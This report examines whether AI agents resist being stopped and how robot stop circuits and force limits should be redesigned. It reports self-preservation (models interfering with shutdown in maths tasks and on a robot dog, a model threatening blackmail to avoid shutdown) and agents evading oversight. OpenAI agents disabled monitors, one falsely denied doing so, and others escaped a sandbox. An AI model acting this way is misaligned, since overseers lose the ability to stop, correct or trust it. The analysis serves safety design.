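The robot should defer to the human if the human makes mistakes less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 60% confident it is right should defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but a robot that is 99% confident should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. People press stop buttons by accident often enough that designers put collars around the buttons, so an overconfident robot could easily conclude that the person is more likely to be wrong than it is.

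### Adding a hand to the calculation

Blocking a stop button can also hurt someone. Suppose the robot is sure its action is worth +10, the human wrongly stops it 10% of the time, and moving an arm in front of the button has a probability p of injuring a hand. If the robot assigns that injury a penalty of c, blocking has an expected value of 10 − pc and waiting has an expected value of 9. Blocking therefore has the higher expected value whenever pc is less than 1.

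If the chance of injury is 1%, the robot will block the button unless it counts a hurt hand as a loss, c, of more than 100, which is ten times the value of finishing the job. If its designers left injuries out of its goal, c is zero and the robot will block the button no matter how likely an injury is.

The injury is still incidental, because the robot would choose a path that avoided the hand if one worked equally well. The result also depends on the robot's estimate of p, so if its camera fails to detect a hand, the robot acts as if it gave no weight to injuring it. A force limit makes any injury milder, as intended, but it also gives a robot that weighs injuries correctly less reason not to shove.

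In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that even a robot uncertain about what a person wants may not defer to them, because it may mishear the answer. In one example, an assistant must decide whether to book a hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her. Booking immediately yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the assistant always acts on the answer it hears, asking becomes worse than booking immediately once it confuses "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time. A robot listening for a shouted "stop" over factory noise could make errors much more often than that, though a button press is much harder to mistake.

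Neth also observes that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may reasonably avoid information, since information can mislead. More fundamentally, nothing in the design of today's language models obviously makes them maximise expected utility. The off-switch game therefore shows when an agent would have a reason to interfere with being stopped, but experiments are needed to measure how often real models do so.

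### Thornley's theorems and Thorstad's dog

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption that the agent is trying to serve the human. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause its being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these requirements are hard to combine.

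According to the first theorem, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the opposite. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will accept larger losses. On this account, a robot planning a whole shift would put up with more trouble to keep its stop button unpressed than one planning its next movement.

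The theorems hold only under certain conditions. For example, the agent's preference between two outcomes must not depend on what else is available, and the agent must not care whether it has tampered with the button if the results are otherwise the same. Thornley sees these conditions as a guide for designers, who can be sure that an agent won't resist being stopped only if it violates at least one of them. In a quick survey, he finds no condition that is clearly both feasible and helpful to violate.

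In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems leave out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could have bad results, as it is in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also not be indifferent between obeying a request and dodging it, so one of Thornley's conditions would fail.

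Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that training does not constrain what an agent does in situations it has never encountered. He replies that current models do apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

These are good objections to the claim Thorstad is examining, that people could not easily shut down an AI system before it caused an existential catastrophe. Part of his case is that such a catastrophe would ruin most of the goals an agent might have, but a crushed finger would ruin hardly any of them. A request to stop a robot arm is also weaker evidence of danger, because people routinely stop robot arms to clear jams and change tools. Thorstad writes that his dog isn't always obedient but would never eat him. That seems right, but a well-meaning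 dog can still knock its owner over while chasing a ball, which is much closer to the problem at the assembly bench.

His point about respect for requests still applies to small harms. Researchers can measure how much current models respect a request to stop.

### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and kept solving problems.

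According to Thorstad, when given no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. This is less alarming than it sounds because they had been told to finish the problems but not to accept being shut down. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

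Schlatter and colleagues report interference in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing text in which a developer sets a model's rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put its rule about stopping in the system prompt, where the person on the factory floor never sees it.

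Thorstad argues that the study is weak evidence of a general problem. It used a single task in which nothing harmful could happen, and he attributes most of the resistance to Grok 4. The first criticism is fair, but the second is a little too strong, because OpenAI's o4-mini also resisted in 23.4% of trials when the system prompt contained the instruction to allow shutdown.

### A robot dog with a red button

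In February 2026, the same research group, Palisade Research, tried the experiment on a robot dog. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that had the task of patrolling a room with the dog. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. A big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", was supposed to shut the robot down at its next action.

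When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%, so the two results are compatible. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made the behaviour less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

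The red button looked like an emergency stop, but unlike a hard-wired stop, it worked through software the model could access. A person who pressed it would have seen no effect, much like with the pendant that failed to move the die-casting robot in 1984. Palisade Research reports no struggle over the button and no injury. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model running a physical machine can defeat a badly designed stop, but it provides no evidence about whether a model would use the machine to physically keep someone away from a well-designed one.

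### Were the instructions just unclear?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, examined the maths experiment in a write-up called *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The investigators, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The models had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, and they couldn't do both.

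They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted anything other than immediately proceeding to the shutdown as a failure, even harmless attempts to save work.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
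| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. All three models always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The threat of replacement made no difference, though it should have brought out a strong drive to survive if the models had one.

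Gemini's written reasoning supports this interpretation. When Gemini was given no instruction about shutdown, a third of the trials in which it failed to comply included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. When it was given a plain instruction to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, and 89% of them included such reasoning.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, independently replicated the result on a smaller scale, using Palisade's code and 100 trials per condition. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of trials with the original instructions and in none with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

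Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found that its own worked better. That fits the explanation, but it also shows how much depends on the wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they warn that ambiguous instructions could cause real accidents when a model controls something.

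A commenter on their write-up accepted the data but disputed the conclusion. The commenter argued that the models work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and that the instruction merely outweighs this reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction for every undesirable shortcut, the commenter added, so some will remain. One of the investigators replied that following orders and protecting the current task explain everything in the experiment, with no need to assume a general tendency towards self-preservation.

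The disagreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because better instructions could solve the problem if unclear instructions are its only cause. But the person at the machine usually didn't write the instructions and can't correct them in an emergency. Even if an agent stops every time in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a thousand robots that each received one stop request a day would ignore about three requests a day in total.

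### Tests on the models of 2026

All those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer ones, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.

The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a request to stop at each point, and recorded the model's next response. The six requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The researchers used 50 recordings from each of three collections and ran 63,000 tests in total.

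An agent that reads "terminate immediately" can't be sure whether the message comes from its operator or from an attacker who has hidden it in a file. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature on the request. When they could check, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests in one collection, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in the third. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests with unsigned requests, and another in which they planted a false request in data that the agent read while working.

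The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In the last column, an agent that stops has made a mistake.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
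| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature made a large difference to some models. Fable 5 stopped almost every time when it could verify the request, but ignored nearly a quarter of requests when it couldn't. It also stopped for only one of the planted requests, so it seems to have been suspicious of unsigned messages in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped readily regardless of who sent the request.

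Either mistake can be serious for a software agent, but on a factory floor, ignoring a genuine command to stop is far worse than obeying an unauthorized one. A robot arm that stops because a stranger shouted at it loses a few minutes of work, while one that keeps going because it can't tell who shouted may break somebody's wrist. A worker with a trapped hand can't provide a digital signature, so in an emergency a robot that takes spoken commands may behave more like the results in the "no signature" column than the more reassuring ones beside it.

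In the collection based on real conversations between programmers and coding agents, 60.8% of the failures came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the request was genuine. In one response, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished piece of work. Another response treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A robot told "stop, you're running out of time" could conceivably speed up.

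The models often gave no reason. In 77% of the failures without a signature, the model continued the task without registering a refusal or a delay. To an observer, this looks the same as a machine that never received the command.

There was some evidence that models are harder to stop near the end of a job. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug-fixing tasks, failures to stop rose from 0.3% at the start of the recordings to 1.2% at the end, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro they rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But on Terminal-Bench 2 they peaked around the middle and then fell, so the pattern isn't general.

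The tests have important limits. The researchers blocked the models' commands from running in the two benchmark collections, and all the tasks were software work. The tests also measured only how a model responds once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. Thorstad recounts an Anthropic experiment in which a model attempted this kind of manipulation. After reading fictional emails, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown.

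Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models score each transcript from 0 to 1 on whether it looked like an evaluation. The bug-fixing transcripts scored 0.95, the Terminal-Bench ones 0.98, and the real programmers' conversations 0.79. The lowest failure rate came from one of the collections that were easiest to recognise as tests.

These tests measure whether a model stops when asked, and a properly designed emergency stop doesn't depend on the model's compliance. GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate of 0.3% is a good result for compliance with a request, but relying on that compliance would be a poor way to protect people's hands.

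In its safety overview for the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6-Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show whether Astra is easier to stop.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 happened during ordinary work, not in tests of whether agents would resist being stopped. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system when it disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

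OpenAI discovered the other case three days later. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's monitor so that the result would match an example it was copying. It then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

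According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both agents were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't consider these incidents among its most severe. The company suggested the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

The agents weakened monitors but didn't touch a stop control, so these aren't strictly cases of shutdown resistance. They do resemble the kind of accident this report covers. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. A task controller with access to a robot's safety settings could do the same with a speed limit or contact threshold that was slowing its work. The false denial also means that an operator can't rely on asking the agent whether its safeguards are still on.

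Agents may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which AI models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers call this "peer preservation" and suggest that it may come from patterns in human writing or from a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations are speculative. If the behaviour carried over to robots, a model supervising a warehouse fleet might not pass on people's commands to stop.

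### Language models at the controls of a robot

A model that can only produce text can't physically block a stop button. Until recently, general-purpose language models were also poor at controlling robots. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested several models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

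Models built for robots do better on narrower jobs. The same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept on a repetitive task, so its success rate isn't comparable with the 61%.

A robot that can pick a part out of a bin has most of the skill it needs to cover a stop button or push a hand aside. It may also do either by accident, and at these success rates accidents are probably the more common danger for now. As with the kick in the Russian electronics store, an investigator would need the machine's records to tell whether the act was deliberate.

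## How should stop controls and force limits change for agents that may resist?

If a robot might cover a stop button or push a hand aside, the designer should put the stop circuit outside the control of the robot's software and at least one stop control out of reach of its arm. Force limits should also cap how long a robot can press on a person, because they currently cap only how hard it presses. People who take resistance seriously disagree about what else is needed. Some think a separate circuit is enough, while others would also train the agent to accept being stopped. Sceptics expect extra safeguards to slow production and lead workers to bypass them.

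### A circuit that ignores the agent

Once a hard-wired stop has cut off a robot's motors, no output from an AI model can drive the arm. Engineers who rely on such a circuit therefore don't need to know the agent's goals, which nobody can measure reliably. They can calculate how often the circuit will fail and test it every morning by pressing a button.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) makes a similar point about software agents. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends the email, so someone can halt the agent by revoking the program's access. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, and that a stop must rely on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

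Perez's study of recorded AI incidents gives some support for spending money on hardware. Two language models coded about 1,400 entries from a public database, and no stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept. In cases of deepfakes and fraud, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while in cases involving vehicles, robots and other machines that act physically, they mostly lacked the technical means. Because the database collects cases of harm, it leaves out stops that worked in time, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often a stop button fails.

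The circuit guarantees that a stop command takes effect once somebody gives it, but it doesn't help a worwho can't reach the button because the arm is in the way. There is therefore a good case for relying on the circuit alone with agents that interfere through software, but a much weaker one with agents that have a body.

### When the agent does the maintenance

The separation may also not last. Engineers usually configure a robot's safety controller from a laptop, and a company that uses AI agents to write robot programs and trace faults may give an agent the same access. The agent could then raise a contact threshold or lengthen the delay before the power goes off. It might do so for the same ordinary reason a technician would, because the safety function keeps interrupting the job. The two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitors in October 2026 were doing routine software work.

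Such changes could each be too small to notice. If an agent raised the threshold by two newtons after every nuisance stop, the threshold would go from 50 newtons to ISO's 140-newton limit for a trapped hand in 45 changes. Perez calls this kind of failure "drift" and considers it more common in realistic settings than open resistance.

Software isolation has already failed on a large scale. Perez describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents set up their own message board and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators thought they were mainly trying to learn how they were being scored. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for this test, and escaping a software sandbox is different from altering a wire. But a stop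 signal sent over a shared network depends on similar barriers.

An agent could also persuade people to bypass safeguards. It might tell a technician that a light barrier is faulty and suggest bypassing it until the spare part comes. Technicians already get similar advice from humans. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey of German safety specialists, some respondents reported that the manufacturer's fitters had given instructions for defeating a safeguard.

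The argument for training is that an agent that accepts being stopped has no reason to look for these routes. One difficulty is that a penalty for evading a stop works only while it outweighs what the agent gains by carrying on, as in the earlier calculation about injuring a hand. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties can't express the rule "never disobey a stop", because the penalty would have to be infinitely large. Instead, the designer has to rank the stop above every other goal. Benavoli and colleagues add that this works only if the surrounding hardware can bring the system to a safe state.

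Training can also make an agent too obedient. In another case in Perez's article, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. With a robot arm, obeying a stranger's command to resume would be more dangerous than obeying one to shut down.

Thorstad quotes an early definition under which a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction, tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break. That would be useful in a maintenance agent, which will find bypassed gates and loose contacts. However, Thorstad argues that the technical methods proposed so far for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce their performance.

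Training seems useful as a second layer, especially for agents that can access safety settings. It shouldn't count towards a stop's performance level, because nobody can give it a failure rate that would hold in untested situations.

### Safeguards that workers bypass

Some safeguards slow work considerably. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024), 27 volunteers repeatedly walked into the workspace of a moving robot arm. The task took about two and a half times as long with fixed safety zones, sized for the arm's longest stopping time, as with zones that the computer continually resized to suit the arm's motion. The volunteers entered on purpose, so an ordinary shift would lose less time.

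Stops with no visible cause are probably more irritating than slow work. In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, Brandt (2023) imagines two robot arms that differ only in that one stops at a force of 1 newton and the other at 50. Both meet ISO's guidance, but a loose cable could stop the sensitive one, and someone annoyed by such stops may disable the function altogether. The article first appeared on the blog of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms, but the argument is sensible. In *Ignoring Robot Stops*, Universal Robots warns that an arm can also stop when its program pushes it too close to its limits, and advises customers to adjust the program, for example by reducing accelerations.

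Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people, most of them safety professionals, answered DGUV's survey about bypassed safeguards on machines in general. On average, they estimated that someone had bypassed a safeguard on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also affects people who don't know about it.

Respondents named troubleshooting most often, at 63.3%, and just over half named setup and repair. About half said a superior had known of a case. In companies that tolerated bypassing, 36.8% reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% in other companies. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassed safeguards.

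These are estimates by people who chose to answer a short questionnaire, which the institute advertised at trade fairs and on social media. Most respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, but the figures don't clearly show a decline. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 1,000 experts and investigated some 200 machines. According to DGUV, it found that people had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The new survey's estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6% of machines.

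The survey gives more reason to avoid adding gates than to avoid adding sensors. 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a gate with a switch. Only 14.9% said the same of protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. The survey had no category for emergency stops.

The objection about cost is therefore serious for measures that stop a robot when nobody is in danger, but it hardly applies to moving a button or cutting a data link, which don't interrupt the work. Designers can also remove the reason people bypass safeguards. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes, such as one that uses an enabling device, that would let a technician watch the machine move without bypassing a guard.

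### Changes to the stop control

EU law already requires some of the possible changes, at least in part. Others are named proposals or inferences from the accidents and measurements.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| A stop path the task controller can't alter | Required in the EU from January 2027; also proposed by Perez |
| At least one stop outside the robot's reach | Inferred |
| A monitored zone around each control | Inferred |
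| A safe response to a lost signal | Required in the EU |
| A time limit on sustained force | Inferred from the rules for powered gates |
| Going slack when a hand nears a control | Inferred |
| Backing away when pushed | Inferred from a 1986 proposal by Sanderson and colleagues for obstructed robots |
| No automatic restart | Required after an emergency stop; inferred for stops that a person causes by contact |

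Besides banning dangerous changes to safety settings, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software against accidental or intentional corruption. Machines must also collect evidence of any intervention in their software. The EU's AI Act adds little for now. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

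The Regulation doesn't specify how to keep the task controller out. One way, which is an inference, is to use a one-way link for the safety controller to report its state and require a physical key to change its settings. A maintenance agent could then recommend a new threshold, but a person would have to turn the key. That person should compare each request with the original setting, because 45 small changes would each pass if compared only with the previous setting.

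A stop that software can't influence may come at a bad moment, such as when a robot arm is holding a casting above someone's feet. A category 1 stop with a fixed time limit gives the arm a chance to keep hold of the casting. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, notes that the electrical standard also lets an emergency stop leave the power on if this prevents additional hazards and a monitor checks that the machine stays still. If the agent may resist, the safety controller would have to do this monitoring.

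### How far away is far enough?

A fixed arm with a reach of 1.3 metres, holding a part that sticks out another 0.3 metres, can block or strike anything within 1.6 metres of its base. At least one stop control therefore has to be farther from the base than that, plus a margin.

The margin depends on which way the button faces. If it faces away from the robot, the person using it stands on the far side and a small margin is enough. If it faces the robot, the person stands between the button and the robot with their back to the arm and takes up about half a metre, so the button must be at least 2.1 metres from the base. Manufacturers often quote reach without the gripper, so the gripper's length has to be added. A part that slips out of the gripper may travel farther. If it leaves horizontally at one metre per second from a height of one metre, it lands about 0.45 metres away.

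The extra distance adds very little delay for someone who is free to walk. A worker who stands 0.8 metres from the base and can stretch 0.7 metres has to move another 0.6 metres to reach a button at 2.1 metres, which takes about 0.4 seconds at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm has pinned that worker, they can't reach the button, and even someone pinned at 1.3 metres could stretch only to 2.0 metres. Colleagues can still press the outer button, but a trapped person needs a second one within reach or an arm that lets go.

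The Machinery Regulation requires control devices to be outside danger zones, except where devices such as emergency stops and teach pendants need to be inside. It doesn't require that at least one stop be outside. The regulation also requires manual stopping of the moving parts to be "unimpeded", which might cover an arm parked in front of its own stop button. But this rule appears among the requirements for control systems, so a court could read it more narrowly.

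No fixed distance can keep a stop post out of reach of a robot that can drive or walk, because at one metre per second the robot covers 2.1 metres in about two seconds. Several posts are harder to block. If they are six metres apart and the robot is standing at the nearest one, a person who walks from there at 1.6 metres per second reaches the next in 3.75 seconds, more than two metres ahead of the robot. Someone who walks at one metre per second gains no lead, and in a fleet another robot may already be standing at the next post.

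A worn stop control goes wherever the person goes. A robot could defeat it only by holding the person's arms or forging the radio signal, because jamming the signal would stop the robot. Koetsier describes the planned safety system for the humanoid Digit 5 as "outside-in" because it adds a pendant and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. People forget to wear such devices, so a workplace with mobile robots would be wise to have stop posts as well.

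### Keeping the arm away from the button

A safety controller that monitors the arm's position can also keep the arm out of a zone around each control. Suppose the zone extends 0.3 metres from the button, to leave room for a hand. If the arm moves at speed v, the controller reacts in t_react and the brakes stop the arm steadily in t_stop, the arm travels:

distance = v × (t_react + t_stop/2)

An arm moving at one metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, travels 0.25 metres before it stops. The controller therefore has to begin the stop when the arm is 0.55 metres from the button if the arm is to stop 0.3 metres short of it. On a small bench that would rule out much of the workspace, so moving the button would be easier.

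If entering the zone stops the robot, an agent that tries to avoid being stopped has a reason to stay out, even if it gives no weight to the person's safety. The Machinery Regulation already requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within a defined movement space, and designers could keep the controls outside that space.

The zone fails if the safety controller uses the wrong positions or dimensions. For example, the zone doesn't move with a pendant that someone puts down on the bench. A long part may also stick into the zone while the gripper stays outside, so the calculation should assume the longest part the robot handles and not rely on the task controller to report the length. A late stop could also leave the arm braked in front of the button. The safety controller would then need to check that nobody is behind the arm before backing it away slowly.

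### When the signal disappears

The Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically and immediately if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The manufacturer has to choose that time. If the time is half a second, a robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre before it starts to brake. A shorter time causes more false stops. If each of 50 robots lost its signal once an hour, there would be 400 false stops in an eight-hour shift, and operators would soon want to lengthen the time or disable the check.

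A humanoid can't simply cut power when it loses the signal. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable posture, while a neural network estimates whether the robot could stop safely at that moment. The estimate could help the robot slow down before it reaches a position where it can't stop safely, but it should not be able to block the stop button.

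*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes stopping software that suits agents that may resist. The software takes over after the stop command and receives no information about the robot's task, so an unfinished job can't affect how the robot stops. But it needs the robot's motors to work, and it wouldn't protect against a task controller that could overwrite it.

### Changes to the force limits

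A robot arm could have a time limit on sustained force like the one for powered gates, whose force must drop to 25 newtons within five seconds. But an agent could get around a timer that resets after each push. If an arm may press with 140 newtons for up to half a second at a time, it could press for 0.4 seconds, pause for 0.1 and repeat, and the force on a person would average 112 newtons for as long as the arm continued. The limit should therefore cover the total force over several seconds as well as each push.

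A force sensor can't distinguish a person from a workpiece. If an arm is holding down a spring-loaded cover while a worker fastens it, a limit on how long the arm can apply force could make it let go too early and send the cover into the worker's face. A clamp would be safer for that kind of job, with the time limit reserved for places where the arm is likely to touch people.

An arm could also go slack when a hand approaches a control, meaning that its motors would carry the weight of the arm and its load but not resist a push, as when a worker guides the arm by hand. If the motors switched off and no brakes engaged, the arm would fall. The controller also needs the correct load weight. If it compensates for five kilograms when the gripper is empty, the arm pushes upwards with about 49 newtons. Going slack also depends on a sensor detecting the hand, and it may not free a hand that the arm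 has already trapped.

A machine can back away when pushed without a hand detector. This also helps when nobody uses the stop button, which can happen even when the button is close and clearly marked. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, caught a man who had fallen at the bottom, and his shirt began to choke him. The station's cameras recorded people walking past for over twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

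A threshold between 20 and 50 newtons should also avoid the constant stops that Brandt warns about. The arm should yield while the gripper keeps its hold, because the Regulation does not allow any piece the machine is holding to fall. An arm that moves away from one person can still hit another, so it should retreat slowly and only a short distance, back along the path it came by.

Restart rules are looser for other stops than for emergency stops. The Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, and *Physical AI* notes that ISO/TS 15066 permits automatic resumption under defined conditions. For agents that may resist, any stop that a person causes by touching the robot should last until a person resets it, and the task controller should be unable to send the reset. The deaths at the driverless forklift and the palletizer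 support part of this recommendation, although no agent was involved.

Manual resets take up about 4% of an eight-hour shift if a robot stops 20 times and each reset takes a minute. A reset can also be dangerous, as it was for the 18-year-old whose colleague restarted a robot from outside its enclosure. The Regulation requires that operators be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts. A robot that has stopped on top of someone needs a way to release them before anyone resets it.

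### Withdrawing permission at random

Most stop tests check whether the machine halts when someone presses the button. In *Physical AI Safety*, an Automation World article, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes a broader test in which the tester withdraws the robot's authorisation at random points in its task and checks its behaviour against an approved exit plan. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends documenting who approved the exit and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, the part that produces the motion.

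The plan is necessary because stopping halfway can be dangerous. A robot with an empty gripper can stop immediately, but one that has lifted a part may have to put it down first. Withdrawn permission also differs from a fault or a hazard. A supervisor may cancel a job while a robot is unscrewing a cover, even though nothing is broken and nobody is in danger. Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define suitable exits, but advises companies to check that they cover every case.

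Random timing helps to find brief weaknesses. If a robot responds badly during only 2% of its cycle, about 150 random withdrawals give a 95% chance of hitting that part at least once. Three hundred withdrawals without a failure would show, with similar confidence, that the robot fails in no more than about 1% of cases. That is useful evidence about an agent's behaviour but far too weak for the stop circuit. Showing by testing alone that the circuit fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years.

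The test doesn't show whether a robot gets in the way of a person about to press the button. A separate experiment could measure this, although it is an inference and not a published proposal. A person walks towards the button 200 times and towards a nearby shelf 200 times, with both at the same distance from the arm. The arm moves at low speed, and a colleague holds a separate stop. If the arm is in front of the button in 5% of the walks to the shelf and 15% of the walks to the button, chance is an unlikely explanation. The robot might still be reacting only to where the person is standing, so the testers should repeat the experiment with a dummy button that the agent has been told is disconnected.

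Testers should also give the agent an ordinary maintenance job and compare the checksum of the safety settings before and after. Since models can often recognise a test, some withdrawals should happen during normal production, when stopping is known to be safe. For humanoids, most of the work has to begin in simulation. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors* calls it unsafe and impractical to find the limits of safe stopping on a real robot, because a failed trial can end in a fall.
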